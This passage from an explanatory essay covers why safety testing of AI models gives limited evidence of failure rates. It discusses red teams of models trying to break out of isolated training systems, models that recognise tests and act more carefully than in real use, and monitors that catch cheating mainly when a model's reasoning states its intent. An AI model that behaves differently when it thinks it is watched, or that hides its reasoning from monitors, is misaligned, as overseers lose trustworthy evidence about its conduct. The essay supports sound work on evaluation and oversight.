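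Developers employ red teams, who try to make the system fail before outsiders do. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from its isolated training systems or break through other barriers. A successful attempt reveals a weakness, but the developer cannot calculate a failure probability from the number of unsuccessful ones, because the team's attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will do. Unsuccessful attempts are also weak evidence that the barriers would stop a later model that is better at finding gaps.

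### Models that recognise a test

Calibration assumes that the system treats test cases the same way as real ones. A language model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave more carefully than it would in use. If it never fails in tests it recognises, those runs provide no evidence about its failure rate in use. If a model completes 3,000 independent runs without failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only 300 count, and its failure rate in use could be as high as about 1%. If it recognises 99%, only 30 count, and the rate could be almost 10%.

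These effects combine. If the model recognised 27 of the 30 scenarios in the earlier example, the runs on the other three would provide about as much evidence as 27 independent runs, and the 3,000 clean runs would support an upper bound of only about 10% on the failure rate. More runs of the same kind would not help much, but more realistic scenarios could.

A blocking threshold of the kind OpenAI proposed would limit this loss. If the developer could be sure that the model recognises at most 10% of the tests, 2,700 of 3,000 independent runs would count, and the supported rate would rise only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But recognition is hard to measure. Testers can look for it in the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without any sign of this appearing there. OpenAI similarly notes that monitoring catches cheating more easily when the model's reasoning includes the intention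 to cheat. The measured share of recognised tests is therefore probably too low, and the developer needs a margin for that as well.

### Evidence from limited use

Tests can also miss failures because they differ from real work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and added monitoring of whole runs instead of single actions before restoring limited access. It concludes that evaluations are most useful when they match the kinds and lengths of run in real use. Improving the model on the new evaluations also made it behave more safely in use, which suggests that they measured something real. But such evaluations can cover only the kinds of failure that have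 already happened.

Limited use also produces evidence about real tasks while exposing fewer people to failures. If a developer's staff gave a model 100,000 tasks a week, three weeks without a failure would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 at 95% confidence. This assumes that the tasks are independent, that outcomes are checked, and that staff use the model as the public will. The last assumption is weak for deliberate misuse, because few employees will spend much time trying to make the model do harm.
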